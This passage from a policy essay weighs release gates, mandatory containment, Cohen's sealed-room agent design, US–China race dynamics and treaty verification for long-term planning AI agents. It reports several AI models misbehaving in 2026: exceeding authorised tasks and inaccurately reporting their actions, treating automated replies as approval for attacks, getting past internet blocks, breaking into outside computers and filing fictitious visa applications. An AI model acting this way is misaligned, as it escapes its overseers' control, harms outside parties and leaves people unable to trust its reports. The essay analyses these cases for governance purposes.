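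On September 28, OpenAI said it had shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model sometimes went beyond its authorised task and inaccurately reported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Mint adds that the model was less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

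This is the best evidence that a company's own release checks can stop a valuable product. OpenAI was competing closely with Anthropic at the time, and no law required it to wait. But the faults were visible in tests, and an agent willing to wait until after release would not have shown them.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, seven weeks later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). A gate is meant to encourage developers to fix models that fail, but a pass means less if the developer can keep trying. In the earlier example, unsafe agents passed a test 10% of the time, and a pass cut the risk from 20% to 2.6%. If a developer may make up to five attempts, and its changes don't make an unsafe agent safer but give it a new 10% chance of passing each time, 41% of unsafe agents will eventually pass and the risk after a pass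 is 9%. OpenAI's changes may have made the model much safer, but a regulator would need to see the failed attempts as well as the final result.

### Gates that companies can move

A company can also change the safety conditions it sets for itself. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, and the policy now relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports instead.

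Anthropic's position is defensible, because a pause by one company may achieve little if its rivals continue. But the change removes the commitment when competition is closest, which is also when a company is most tempted to rush. A company may still stop under such pressure, as OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 shows, but the history of Anthropic's pledge shows that outsiders cannot rely on companies to do so.

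### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turns some of these promises into legal duties. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades human control. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments.

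SB 53 sets no pass mark and gives no official the power to block a release. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A company may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the law would not prevent a change like Anthropic's. The law does cover models that a company uses only internally. The company's framework must address the catastrophic risks of that use, and the company must regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of those risks.

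The European Union has stronger powers over models on its market. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce any serious risks they find. They don't need approval before release, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself and require its developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

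These powers mostly depend on the developer placing the model on the European market. The Act exempts research, testing and development before that point, and its rules for general-purpose models largely leave out purely internal use. The Commission could therefore withdraw a dangerous planner from the market but would have little power over one that its developer never sold. California would learn of that planner but could not stop it. Neither law would have required OpenAI to get permission for the evaluation that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

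### The purchasing agent in stages

Staging would deal well with the purchasing agent's ordinary mistakes. OpenAI tested how often its models made unauthorised transactions in deliberately difficult workplace tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 38% of cases and Astra in 6.8%. With a policy on when to ask for confirmation, the rates fell to 7.4% and 4.3%. If the purchasing agent made such a mistake in 4.3% of its orders, it would have about a 99% chance of making at least one in its first 100 orders, so the developer would find the fault while a human buyer was still signing everything.

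But that buyer has to read the orders. In AISI's simulations, Astra often asked for permission before an attack and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A manufacturer that approves routine requests automatically might send the purchasing agent a similar automated reply.

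Suppose the developer fixes the mistakes and collects 3,000 clean orders from 30 plants in a month. It can now say that fewer than one order in 1,000 is likely to go wrong under those conditions. It can't say whether an agent with a full year ahead of it would seize control of its off switch, because no agent has yet had a full year. The developer would have to begin the last stage, letting some agents run that long, to get the evidence needed to justify it. By the time it had 300 clean years, 300 manufacturers would have handed over their purchasing, and some would have laid off their human buyers.

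## Mandatory containment

Mandatory containment would keep the purchasing agent away from real manufacturers altogether, and inspectors would judge the barriers around it, not its behaviour.

### What the law would specify

Laboratories that handle dangerous microbes already work under a duty of this kind. Biosafety levels run from 1, for microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill, to 4, for viruses such as Ebola. At level 4, staff wear suits with their own air supply or work through sealed cabinets. In the United States the levels are official guidance, but federal law adds binding rules for a list of especially dangerous microbes and toxins. A similar law for planning agents might look like this:

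| Question | Possible rule for planning agents | US rule for listed microbes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which systems? | Long-term planning agents trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP | Microbes and toxins named on a federal list |
| Which phases? | Training, testing and internal use | Possession, use and transfer |
| What isolation? | No live outside connection, and limits that hold even if the agent tries to get past them | Equipment and procedures that suit the microbe and the work |
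| Who inspects? | A public authority that can attack the barriers itself | The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Department of Agriculture |
| What must the operator report? | Every breach and serious attempt, immediately | Theft, loss or release, immediately |
| What follows a breach? | The developer stops every run with the same weakness until the authority lets it restart | The regulator can suspend or revoke the laboratory's registration, and penalties may follow |

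Internal use is the hardest phase to cover, because a company's engineers want agents that can work on its real systems. It is also dangerous. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, warn that internal agents might falsify safety experiments or use the company's computers for unauthorised research. They want developers to have tools that detect such misuse even when an agent tries to subvert them, and to quickly tell their home governments about any emerging catastrophic risk. They estimate that most of the necessary safety practices take over two years to prepare.

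The law would also have to specify how complete the isolation must be. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher cited in *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, said that physically separating data centres from the internet would mean stationing research teams at sites around the world. He doubted the extra security would justify the cost. OpenAI instead gives models in training a large stored collection of web pages, so they can practise browsing without affecting real sites.

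Inspectors would have to commission attacks by AI agents on a developer's network rather than rely on the developer's description of it. OpenAI cut most of the connections through which its models might reach the internet, then told its own agents to attack the remaining services. The agents found vulnerabilities in almost every one, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Inspectors would have to repeat the attacks as models improve, because newer agents may get past barriers that stopped earlier ones.

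### The accident record of laboratories

Laboratories with strict containment rules still have accidents. In 1978 a medical photographer who worked a floor above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, England, caught the disease and died. In 2004 researchers at an institute in Beijing caught SARS, and the infection spread to other people and killed one. In 2014 a CDC laboratory sent anthrax samples to colleagues in less secure rooms, possibly exposing dozens of staff. A US Army laboratory in Utah shipped live anthrax to other laboratories for more than a decade.

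In the last three cases, physical containment worked, but staff moved live material out because they wrongly believed they had killed it. A laboratory can improve its check before removal by trying to grow the microbe from a sample. Nobody has an equivalent check for a planning agent that is about to leave containment.

Microbes also don't look for a way out. Suppose a laboratory's barrier has a gap on 1% of working days, and a spill that could pass through it happens independently on 1% of working days. Both would happen on the same day about once in 10,000 working days, or 40 years. An agent that tested an equally leaky barrier every working day would find a gap after 100 days on average. The accident record of laboratories therefore understates the risk from agents that have a motive to escape.

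### Cohen's sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) tried to remove that motive in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*. Their design, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, runs on a disconnected computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. The agent works in time-limited episodes and chooses actions to maximise only the current episode's total reward. When the operator presses the button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, and any unused steps earn zero reward.

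In an episode of ten steps, good answers can earn a total reward of 10. If the agent persuades the operator to leave after the fourth step and do something on its behalf, it earns at most 4, however much power it gains outside. Making the same request at the last step doesn't affect its total, because its rewards for the episode can no longer change. A capable agent would still understand how its words affect the outside world, but those effects don't count toward its reward.

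The room alone would not remove the agent's reason to get out if its reward were counted over twelve months. A containment law based on Cohen's design would therefore have to regulate the reward period as well as the room.

The argument has a gap, which the paper tries to close. The agent has to learn what its reward depends on, and it may conclude that its reward is the number stored in the computer, whatever the operator gave. Someone could change a stored number after the door opens, so events outside would matter again. The design deals with this by favouring hypotheses that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. If a hypothesis needs ℓ units of memory, then

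initial weight ∝ β^ℓ

where β is between 0 and 1. Predicting outside events as well as the room should take extra memory, so a small β favours hypotheses in which the agent's effects on the outside world cannot change the episode's rewards. As β approaches zero, the probability that the agent eventually uses only such hypotheses approaches 100%.

The safety result holds only eventually, which is an important limitation because the proof doesn't cover early episodes. The proof also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer and that the dangerous hypotheses need more memory. The evidence for the memory assumption is indirect. Among fairly successful agents on a public leaderboard, those in larger simulated environments used more memory. Nobody could run the exact algorithm, because it would have to simulate the whole world many times. A practical version would be an approximation,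 and somebody would have to show that the safety result still applied to it.

The design also makes the agent less useful. On the Center for AI Policy Podcast, Cohen acknowledged that a boxed agent could not interact with the economy at high frequency, since a person has to carry its answers out of the room. The agent earns its reward by convincing the operator, who may not notice a mistake. The 2019 paper treats this as a fault people can fix by trial and error. If a proposal fails, for example, operators can bring the next one to the agent and ask for the best argument against it. This approach would suit research into new medical treatments much better than work that needs a decision every few minutes.

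### How companies responded to the incidents of 2026

AI companies tightened their own containment after their agents broke into outside computers. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI first stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for any work that could run code or reach the internet. It then assessed individual jobs before letting them resume. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that the company kept its largest planned run on hold while it collected more evidence from smaller ones. Anthropic suspended external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

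These measures did not prevent the September incident, in which an OpenAI research model got past a block on internet access. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* reports that OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, then resumed on October 1. The company now requires barriers that hold against "sustained, sophisticated attempts" to breach them. In both cases, OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to restart. A containment law could give that decision to an inspector.

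Anthropic also promised in September to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that the company has since begun working with them. Embedded evaluators could do much of a containment inspector's job, but unless a law requires them, a company can end the arrangement.

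On September 28, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Safety cases usually concern deployment, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, but OpenAI would require one during training.

The case would cover training methods, isolation and monitoring. 卜 describes the checks on it in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Another staff member looks for flaws and writes a dissent, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run. Training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alarm in time. According to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express, developers should also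 track whether models recognise tests and should set levels that block further training.

These rules would make it harder for one enthusiastic team to push a dangerous run through. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, the guidelines do not cover internal use, and OpenAI calls a full safety case an aspiration. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi judged that the plan would be a great improvement if fully implemented, but might still not be enough.

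### Developments since October

After Anthropic disclosed that its models had misused government websites, for instance by filing fictitious visa applications, the White House demanded on October 9 that companies report security breaches. A containment law would need a similar requirement. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) calls the demand a reporting mandate. According to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, companies must report breaches immediately and repair the harm, but the White House statement specified no penalties. The statement also set no standard for the barriers that are supposed to prevent breaches.

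The companies have continued to write their own standards. DT Next's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* reports that Anthropic restricted some types of internet access during the testing phase of training. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, that a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before release. It added that the Hugging Face incident had shown why isolation alone is not enough for highly capable models.

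Amodei's November essay goes further by asking Congress for binding rules. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he wants developers to assess the risks of internal training and use, and would allow training to be blocked if a model's capabilities pass certain limits and its safeguards have not improved to match. A developer would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to improve later ones. This would be a narrow containment duty, since it covers only one kind of internal use for a fixed time. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day version voluntarily.

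Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). On the same day, OpenAI proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems, starting with proof that they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Casar responded to Amodei's essay by saying Congress should ban AI too powerful for people to control.

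### What delay can buy

The central objection to containment is that it only postpones the decision about release. Customers buy an agent so that it can act in the world, and the developer will eventually ask to connect it. The regulator must then decide whether the agent is safe to release, just as a licensing authority would. A year without a breach may mean that the barriers were strong or that the agent never tested them, and in either case the regulator still would not know what the agent would do with access to a bank account.

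Supporters can reply that delay gives researchers time to find an answer and lets them study the capable agent itself instead of extrapolating from weaker ones. The benefit depends on how long the delay lasts. If researchers have a 10% chance each year of finding a reliable way to verify advanced planners, a 14-day wait gives them a 0.4% chance and a 90-day wait 2.6%. Five years gives 41% and ten years 65%. Short waits are useful for finding software faults and fixing barriers, but a law meant to allow time for new theory would have to keep agents contained until researchers develop it.

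The barriers would have to last equally long. A 1% chance of a serious breach each year adds up to nearly 10% over ten years. An effective ban on building the agent would give researchers the same ten years without that risk, but they could study only weaker agents. Containment is the better choice only if access to the real agent speeds up the research enough to justify the chance of an escape. That is plausible for agents whose attacks people can still detect and stop, but much harder to defend for one that could take lasting control after a single breach.

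### The purchasing agent in a sealed room

The developer could train the purchasing agent on simulated suppliers and stored catalogues. To follow Cohen's design, it would also have to cut the reward period from twelve months to, say, one day. Each morning a human buyer would enter the room, type in stock levels and prices, and score the orders the agent proposed. The buyer would then leave and place the orders.

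The agent could still recommend the $90 pump, but the savings would come months after the episode ended, so its reward would depend on whether the buyer found the recommendation convincing that day. A better plan that the buyer could not follow would score badly. The manufacturer would also miss any discount that expired while the buyer was in the room. The manufacturer would have a good adviser, but the developer had set out to sell an agent that runs purchasing by itself.

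To sell that agent, the developer would have to restore the twelve-month reward, which brings back the motive to take control, and connect the agent to real suppliers, which provides the means. If the developer applies to make both changes after a year without a breach, the inspectors can confirm that the containment worked, but they will never have seen the agent deal with a real supplier or plan for a reward twelve months away.

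## Whether a ban would hand the lead to rivals

A country that bans the purchasing agent, or keeps it in a sealed room, can't stop a foreign developer from selling a similar one to manufacturers elsewhere. The competitiveness argument against a ban has four premises:

1. Long-term planning agents will bring large economic and military gains.
2. A ban binds only the developers who obey it.
3. Developers in rival countries will carry on.
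4. A rival's lead would be worse than the danger the ban avoids.

In the American debate, the rival is nearly always China. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites a version of the argument from the American Enterprise Institute, which noted that Alibaba's chief executive announced a plan for superintelligence, with over $53 billion of investment, shortly after the Statement on Superintelligence. President Trump made his own version of the argument in November, saying "Whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). "SI" is his administration's abbreviation for "super intelligence", its name for AI.

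### What a country would give up

Cohen's ban would leave most AI legal, so a country that adopted it would lose only the gains that require the banned planners. Suppose parts account for half the cost of a machine, and a foreign competitor's AI purchasing agent buys them for 4% less than a human buyer advised by a legal AI system. The competitor can then build the machine for 2% less. That would hurt a manufacturer with thin margins, and the loss could be much larger in research, but neither loss would amount to domination by a foreign power.

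The military claim needs stronger assumptions. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage over every other military only under two conditions. The AI's capabilities would have to jump suddenly, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and the AI would have to defeat existing deterrents, above all the threat of nuclear retaliation. Nobody knows whether a planning agent could do either. Katzke and Futerman also distinguish a race to superintelligence from a general lead in technology, which a country can pursue without building the most dangerous systems.

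### How far behind the rivals are

A national ban would not bind foreign developers, but the United States controls some of what they need. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip China could buy under licence and that China's own chips were "probably many years behind" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). On November 16 the Commerce Department also restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in other countries. Chhabra (2025), of Anthropic, told a Senate committee that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor in whether China closes the gap.

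The gap in models looks much smaller than the gap in chips. The research organisation Epoch AI has estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best models by about four months. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said that the United States was ahead but China was close enough to believe it could catch up (VOA, *US, China plan AI incident channel*). A follower can stay close with fewer chips because training a model to a given level takes less computation over time. If efficiency triples each year, matching a four-month-old model takes about 30% less computation than the original did.

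If the leader stopped for good and its rivals kept their pace, a four-month lead would be gone in four months, and after a year the rivals would be eight months ahead. But the rivals might slow down without a leader to copy. Katzke and Futerman point out that a state which steals a model's weights can close a gap at very little cost, so a leader that keeps going may also be helping its rivals advance.

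### Why a close race is dangerous

A small lead matters for safety as well as for trade. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI has probability s of working and otherwise causes a disaster.

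A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad to it as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. The second team could overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level. Winning that way would be worth about s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win would be worth s(1 − e). It has no reason to overtake as long as

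s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which means s ≤ Δ/e

The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, which makes the chance of disaster 1 − Δ/e. If Δ is at least e, the leader chooses complete safety.

| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Low enmity (e = 0.25) | Medium enmity (e = 0.5) | Maximum enmity (e = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 50% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

A lead of 1 equals what a team could gain by dropping all its precautions. The model gives some support to Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, which urges the United States not to make it easier for China to catch up, because a larger lead leaves more room for safety. But chip controls may also increase enmity. If a policy doubles both the lead (Δ) and enmity (e), the risk stays the same.

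More information about the teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, maximum enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if nobody knows any team's capability and 67% if everyone knows them all. With five teams, the figures are 80% and 83%.

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications, such as assuming that every team feels the same enmity towards every other and that the teams settle on their final safety levels at once instead of reacting to each other over time. Two other limitations matter more for a ban. In the model, teams can achieve complete safety by going slower, whereas Cohen thinks that nobody yet knows how to make an advanced planner safe at any speed. Teams in the model also cannot stop, sign a treaty or sabotage each other.

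Suppose the leader can also choose to drop out. It is 0.1 ahead of the second team, which is 0.5 ahead of the third, and enmity (e) is 0.5. If the leader races, its safety level is 0.2, so its expected payoff is 0.2. If it drops out, the second team can choose complete safety, and the former leader gets 0.5 from its rival's success. At maximum enmity, racing is worth 0.1 and dropping out is worth nothing, so the leader does better by racing. Whether a country should give up the lead therefore depends heavily on how bad it thinks a rival's success would be.

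### Whether rivals would continue

The third premise holds that China would carry on whatever the United States did. That is true in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing even if the other holds back. Katzke and Futerman think the contest is a trust dilemma instead, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does too. Their example gives a state these payoffs (their printed table lists the numbers for the unequal outcomes in the opposite order, which doesn't fit their definition):

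| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11%. If a race would be disastrous, a state needs very little trust in its rival to justify holding back. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, each state would need to be more than 50% confident that the other would hold back.

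Roussel and colleagues examine which of these games the two countries are in. They model a frontrunner and a laggard, assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and find four possible outcomes:

- both states stop, because each fears catastrophe more than defeat;
- both would stop if they trusted each other;
- the frontrunner stops and the laggard races to overtake it;
- both race.

Opponents of a ban predict the third outcome. The fourth is most likely when the states are almost level, so a gap of only four months worsens the prospects for a voluntary halt.

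In a simplified case with two equal states, the choice between racing and holding back depends on how bad a catastrophe would be. If both hold back, each has a 50% chance of a safe win later, worth 0.5 if winning is worth 1. If one races alone, it is sure to finish first but has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. Its expected value is then 0.85 − 0.15C, where C is the harm of a catastrophe relative to the value of winning. Holding back is better only if C is above about 2.3. A government that regards catastrophe as human extinction will easily put C above that, while one that expects a bad but recoverable accident may not.

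Roussel and colleagues concede that both states currently seem to have limited self-interested reasons for a moratorium, but argue that fear of losing control is growing. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. Even so, the paper suggests that the third premise is a claim about what Chinese leaders believe, and those beliefs could change. Xi Jinping told Trump in November that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Such a statement is easy to make, and nobody has tested it by offering China a mutual halt.

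### A race that nobody wins

Katzke and Futerman mainly dispute the fourth premise. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would bring decisive military power and that states act rationally to survive. From those assumptions they derive three dangers.

A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack data centres before the system was finished. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. If no attack came, progress might be too fast for anyone to develop new safeguards, and the developer might lose control of a system strong enough to defeat any army. Even if an American developer kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overpower the country's institutions and destroy the democracy that winning the race was supposed to protect.

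The argument depends on an assumption, and it works best against people who justify a race by military dominance. People who expect gradual, commercial gains can reject both the assumption and the conclusion. But they have less reason to fear a temporary ban, because a country that loses a gradual race can catch up later.

Even so, a rational state may race. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States estimates a 10% chance of losing control of its own system if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead. A treaty that cut the chance of China building one from 20% to 5% would reverse the decision, and so would a rise in the estimated risk of losing control from 10% to 25%. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that Anthropic's Dario Amodei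 has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, though his estimate covers more than loss of control.

If Cohen is right that nobody can make these agents safe, a rival that builds one first gains no usable lead, because the agent would escape the rival's control too. That weakens the fourth premise, but also the case for a ban in one country. An agent that escapes in Shenzhen can reach computers in Chicago, so a country acting alone would remove only the risk from its own developers.

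### Calls to slow down, and the reply

In September 2026 Amodei called for a worldwide slowdown in the development of advanced AI, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed it, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg disagreed that the whole industry needed to slow down. Two months later Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in an essay that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a system a thousand times more capable than they are. Representative Ansari shared the essay and called for an urgent pause and a ban on superintelligence (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

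Amodei's position differs from hers. In November he proposed binding rules, including independent audits, that would apply mainly to frontier companies. A developer that met them could continue.

Trump has refused to slow development. He opposes any international regulation that would "control or stifle" the technology, and in October he set up a unit to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead, iDNES.cz reports. After meeting Xi in November, he said he would accept "reasonable" rules, but not ones that destroyed trillions of dollars of value. But 64% of the 2,140 American adults AP-NORC surveyed in September said AI was developing too quickly, according to IBTimes UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (2026). AP-NORC didn't ask them whether they would accept falling behind China.

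### What the talks with China have produced

*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Trump's officials held a first AI dialogue with China in September, while he was rejecting guardrails in public. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about dangerous incidents and to meet again by November. In early September, Bessent said he also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

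Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. According to Bessent, they agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but that neither side announced a major breakthrough.

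None of these results limits what either country may build. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that even the warning channel would first require both governments to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. McGuire thought the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

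### Checking an international ban

Under a treaty, each country would need to know that the other was not secretly training banned agents. Inspectors could start by checking the chips used for training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes giving each chip a unique identifier, counting the chips at each data centre and checking that nobody has tampered with them. Inspectors could also compare a site's electricity use with what its declared chips should use. If a site declares 10,000 chips that draw 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, it should use 14 megawatts. If it uses 20 megawatts, the extra 6 could power about 4,300 undeclared chips.

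The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would add continuous monitoring at declared sites, including by on-site inspectors. If inspectors could not determine what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off.

| Part of the system | State in December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Finding large data centres | Possible now, because satellites and other national intelligence can detect them |
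| Tracking chip sales | Partial: the US licenses some exports, but is investigating possible smuggling |
| Continuous inspection | The International Atomic Energy Agency does this at nuclear sites; no equivalent exists for AI |
| Checking what chips compute | Needs further research |
| Reporting incidents between governments | The US and China are setting up a channel |

Counting chips would work much better for the treaty by Scher and colleagues, which limits all large training runs, than for Cohen's ban. An imitator and a long-term planner can be trained on the same chips for the same number of hours. To tell them apart, an inspector would have to read the training code, which a government would want to hide from a rival. Katzke and Futerman call this a trade-off between transparency and security, and cite research that identifies it as the main reason arms control is rare. They expect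 it to be manageable for superintelligence because such a project would need the very largest data centres, which states could keep apart from military computers. Training is getting cheaper every year, however, and they concede that cheaper or more widely distributed training would make checking harder.

Verification need not catch every violation. With the payoffs in the earlier example, each state needs to be only 11% confident that the other is complying. But that figure assumes that a state would gain little by racing in secret. If a state could win outright by cheating, and preferred that to mutual restraint, it would cheat even if it were certain that the other side was complying, and the treaty would depend entirely on detection and punishment.

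### The competitive cost of softer rules

The other regimes also slow a developer down, but most let it continue. This comparison assumes that the developer has a four-month lead, counted as 120 days, that rivals keep going, and that the developer does no other useful work while it waits.

| Measure | Delay | Lead that remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government assessment before release, which a June 2026 order asks companies to allow | Up to 30 days | At least 90 days |
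| Anthropic's postponed training run | At least 42 days | At most 78 days |
| Amodei's proposed wait before a new model may help improve later ones | 60 to 90 days per model | 30 to 60 days after one model, none after two |
| Ban on the whole class | No fixed end | None after 120 days |

These figures exaggerate how much the softer measures would slow developers, who rarely stop work during a delay. The assessment in the first row, which Cameron (2026) describes in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, holds up a finished model while its developer can already be training the next. Every release comes a month late, but the delays don't accumulate. A rule that holds up the training of each new model sets developers back further, because each generation's delay also pushes back the next. The effect of Amodei's wait falls in between, as staff could keep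 working with older models.

Strict liability has no waiting period, but it raises developers' costs. A country can impose the same liability on foreign companies that sell to its manufacturers, so its own developers need not lose their home market, though they would still be at a disadvantage abroad. A ban on sale and use could also keep foreign companies from taking the home market, but manufacturers would then be unable to get such agents from any source.

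Mandatory containment has an advantage over a ban for a government worried about rivals. The developer can keep improving a purchasing agent in containment, and the government could allow its release if a foreign agent started to dominate the market. But the government would be making that decision when competitive pressure was greatest, with no more evidence about the agent's behaviour than before. A rival could also steal the contained agent.

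Depending on the standard of proof, licensing can delay an agent by a few weeks or block it as a ban would. An authority that accepts a clean test record might approve the twelve-month purchasing agent in a month. Under a strict standard, it would have to refuse, and the foreign competitor would keep its 2% advantage for as long as that standard applied.

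## Which regime suits agents that cannot be tested

A rule that costs a country little against its rivals may still do nothing about the danger. There are two broad ways to reduce a danger: make people pay for harm afterwards, or tell them beforehand what they may do. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, identified four conditions that should decide between them:

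- whether the company or the authority knows more about the risk;
- whether the company could pay for all the harm it might do;
- whether it would face a lawsuit if it did harm;
- how much each system costs to run.

He concluded that liability should mainly control ordinary accidents, but that governments should directly restrict activities that seriously threaten health or the environment.

### Shavell's conditions applied to planning agents

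Shavell worked out the effect of knowledge in a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). Each company spends an amount x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. The best level of care minimises

x + p(x) × h

Each company knows how much harm it could do, but the regulator knows only how this varies across companies, so it sets one standard to suit the average. Companies that could do little harm then spend too much on care, and those that could do great harm spend too little. Liability avoids this mistake because each company decides for itself how much care to take.

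The purchasing agent's developer has the same kind of advantage, since it knows how many plants depend on the agent and how much money the agent controls. But neither the developer nor the regulator knows whether the agent would seize control of its off switch. Shavell also considers a part of the risk that is common to all companies and known only to the regulator. An authority that received incident reports from every AI developer might learn of such a risk. If developers underestimated it, they would take even less care under liability. The developer's better knowledge is therefore a good reason to use liability for ordinary harm, but not for an escape.

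The conditions about payment and lawsuits matter more, because their effects multiply. If a company has assets y and faces a lawsuit with probability q, it takes only as much care as would suit a harm of

q × (h or y, whichever is smaller)

If a developer with $50 billion in assets could cause $1 trillion of harm and would be sued one time in five, its expected liability for that harm would be 0.2 × $50 billion = $10 billion. It would therefore take the care appropriate to a $10 billion harm, which is 1% of the actual harm.

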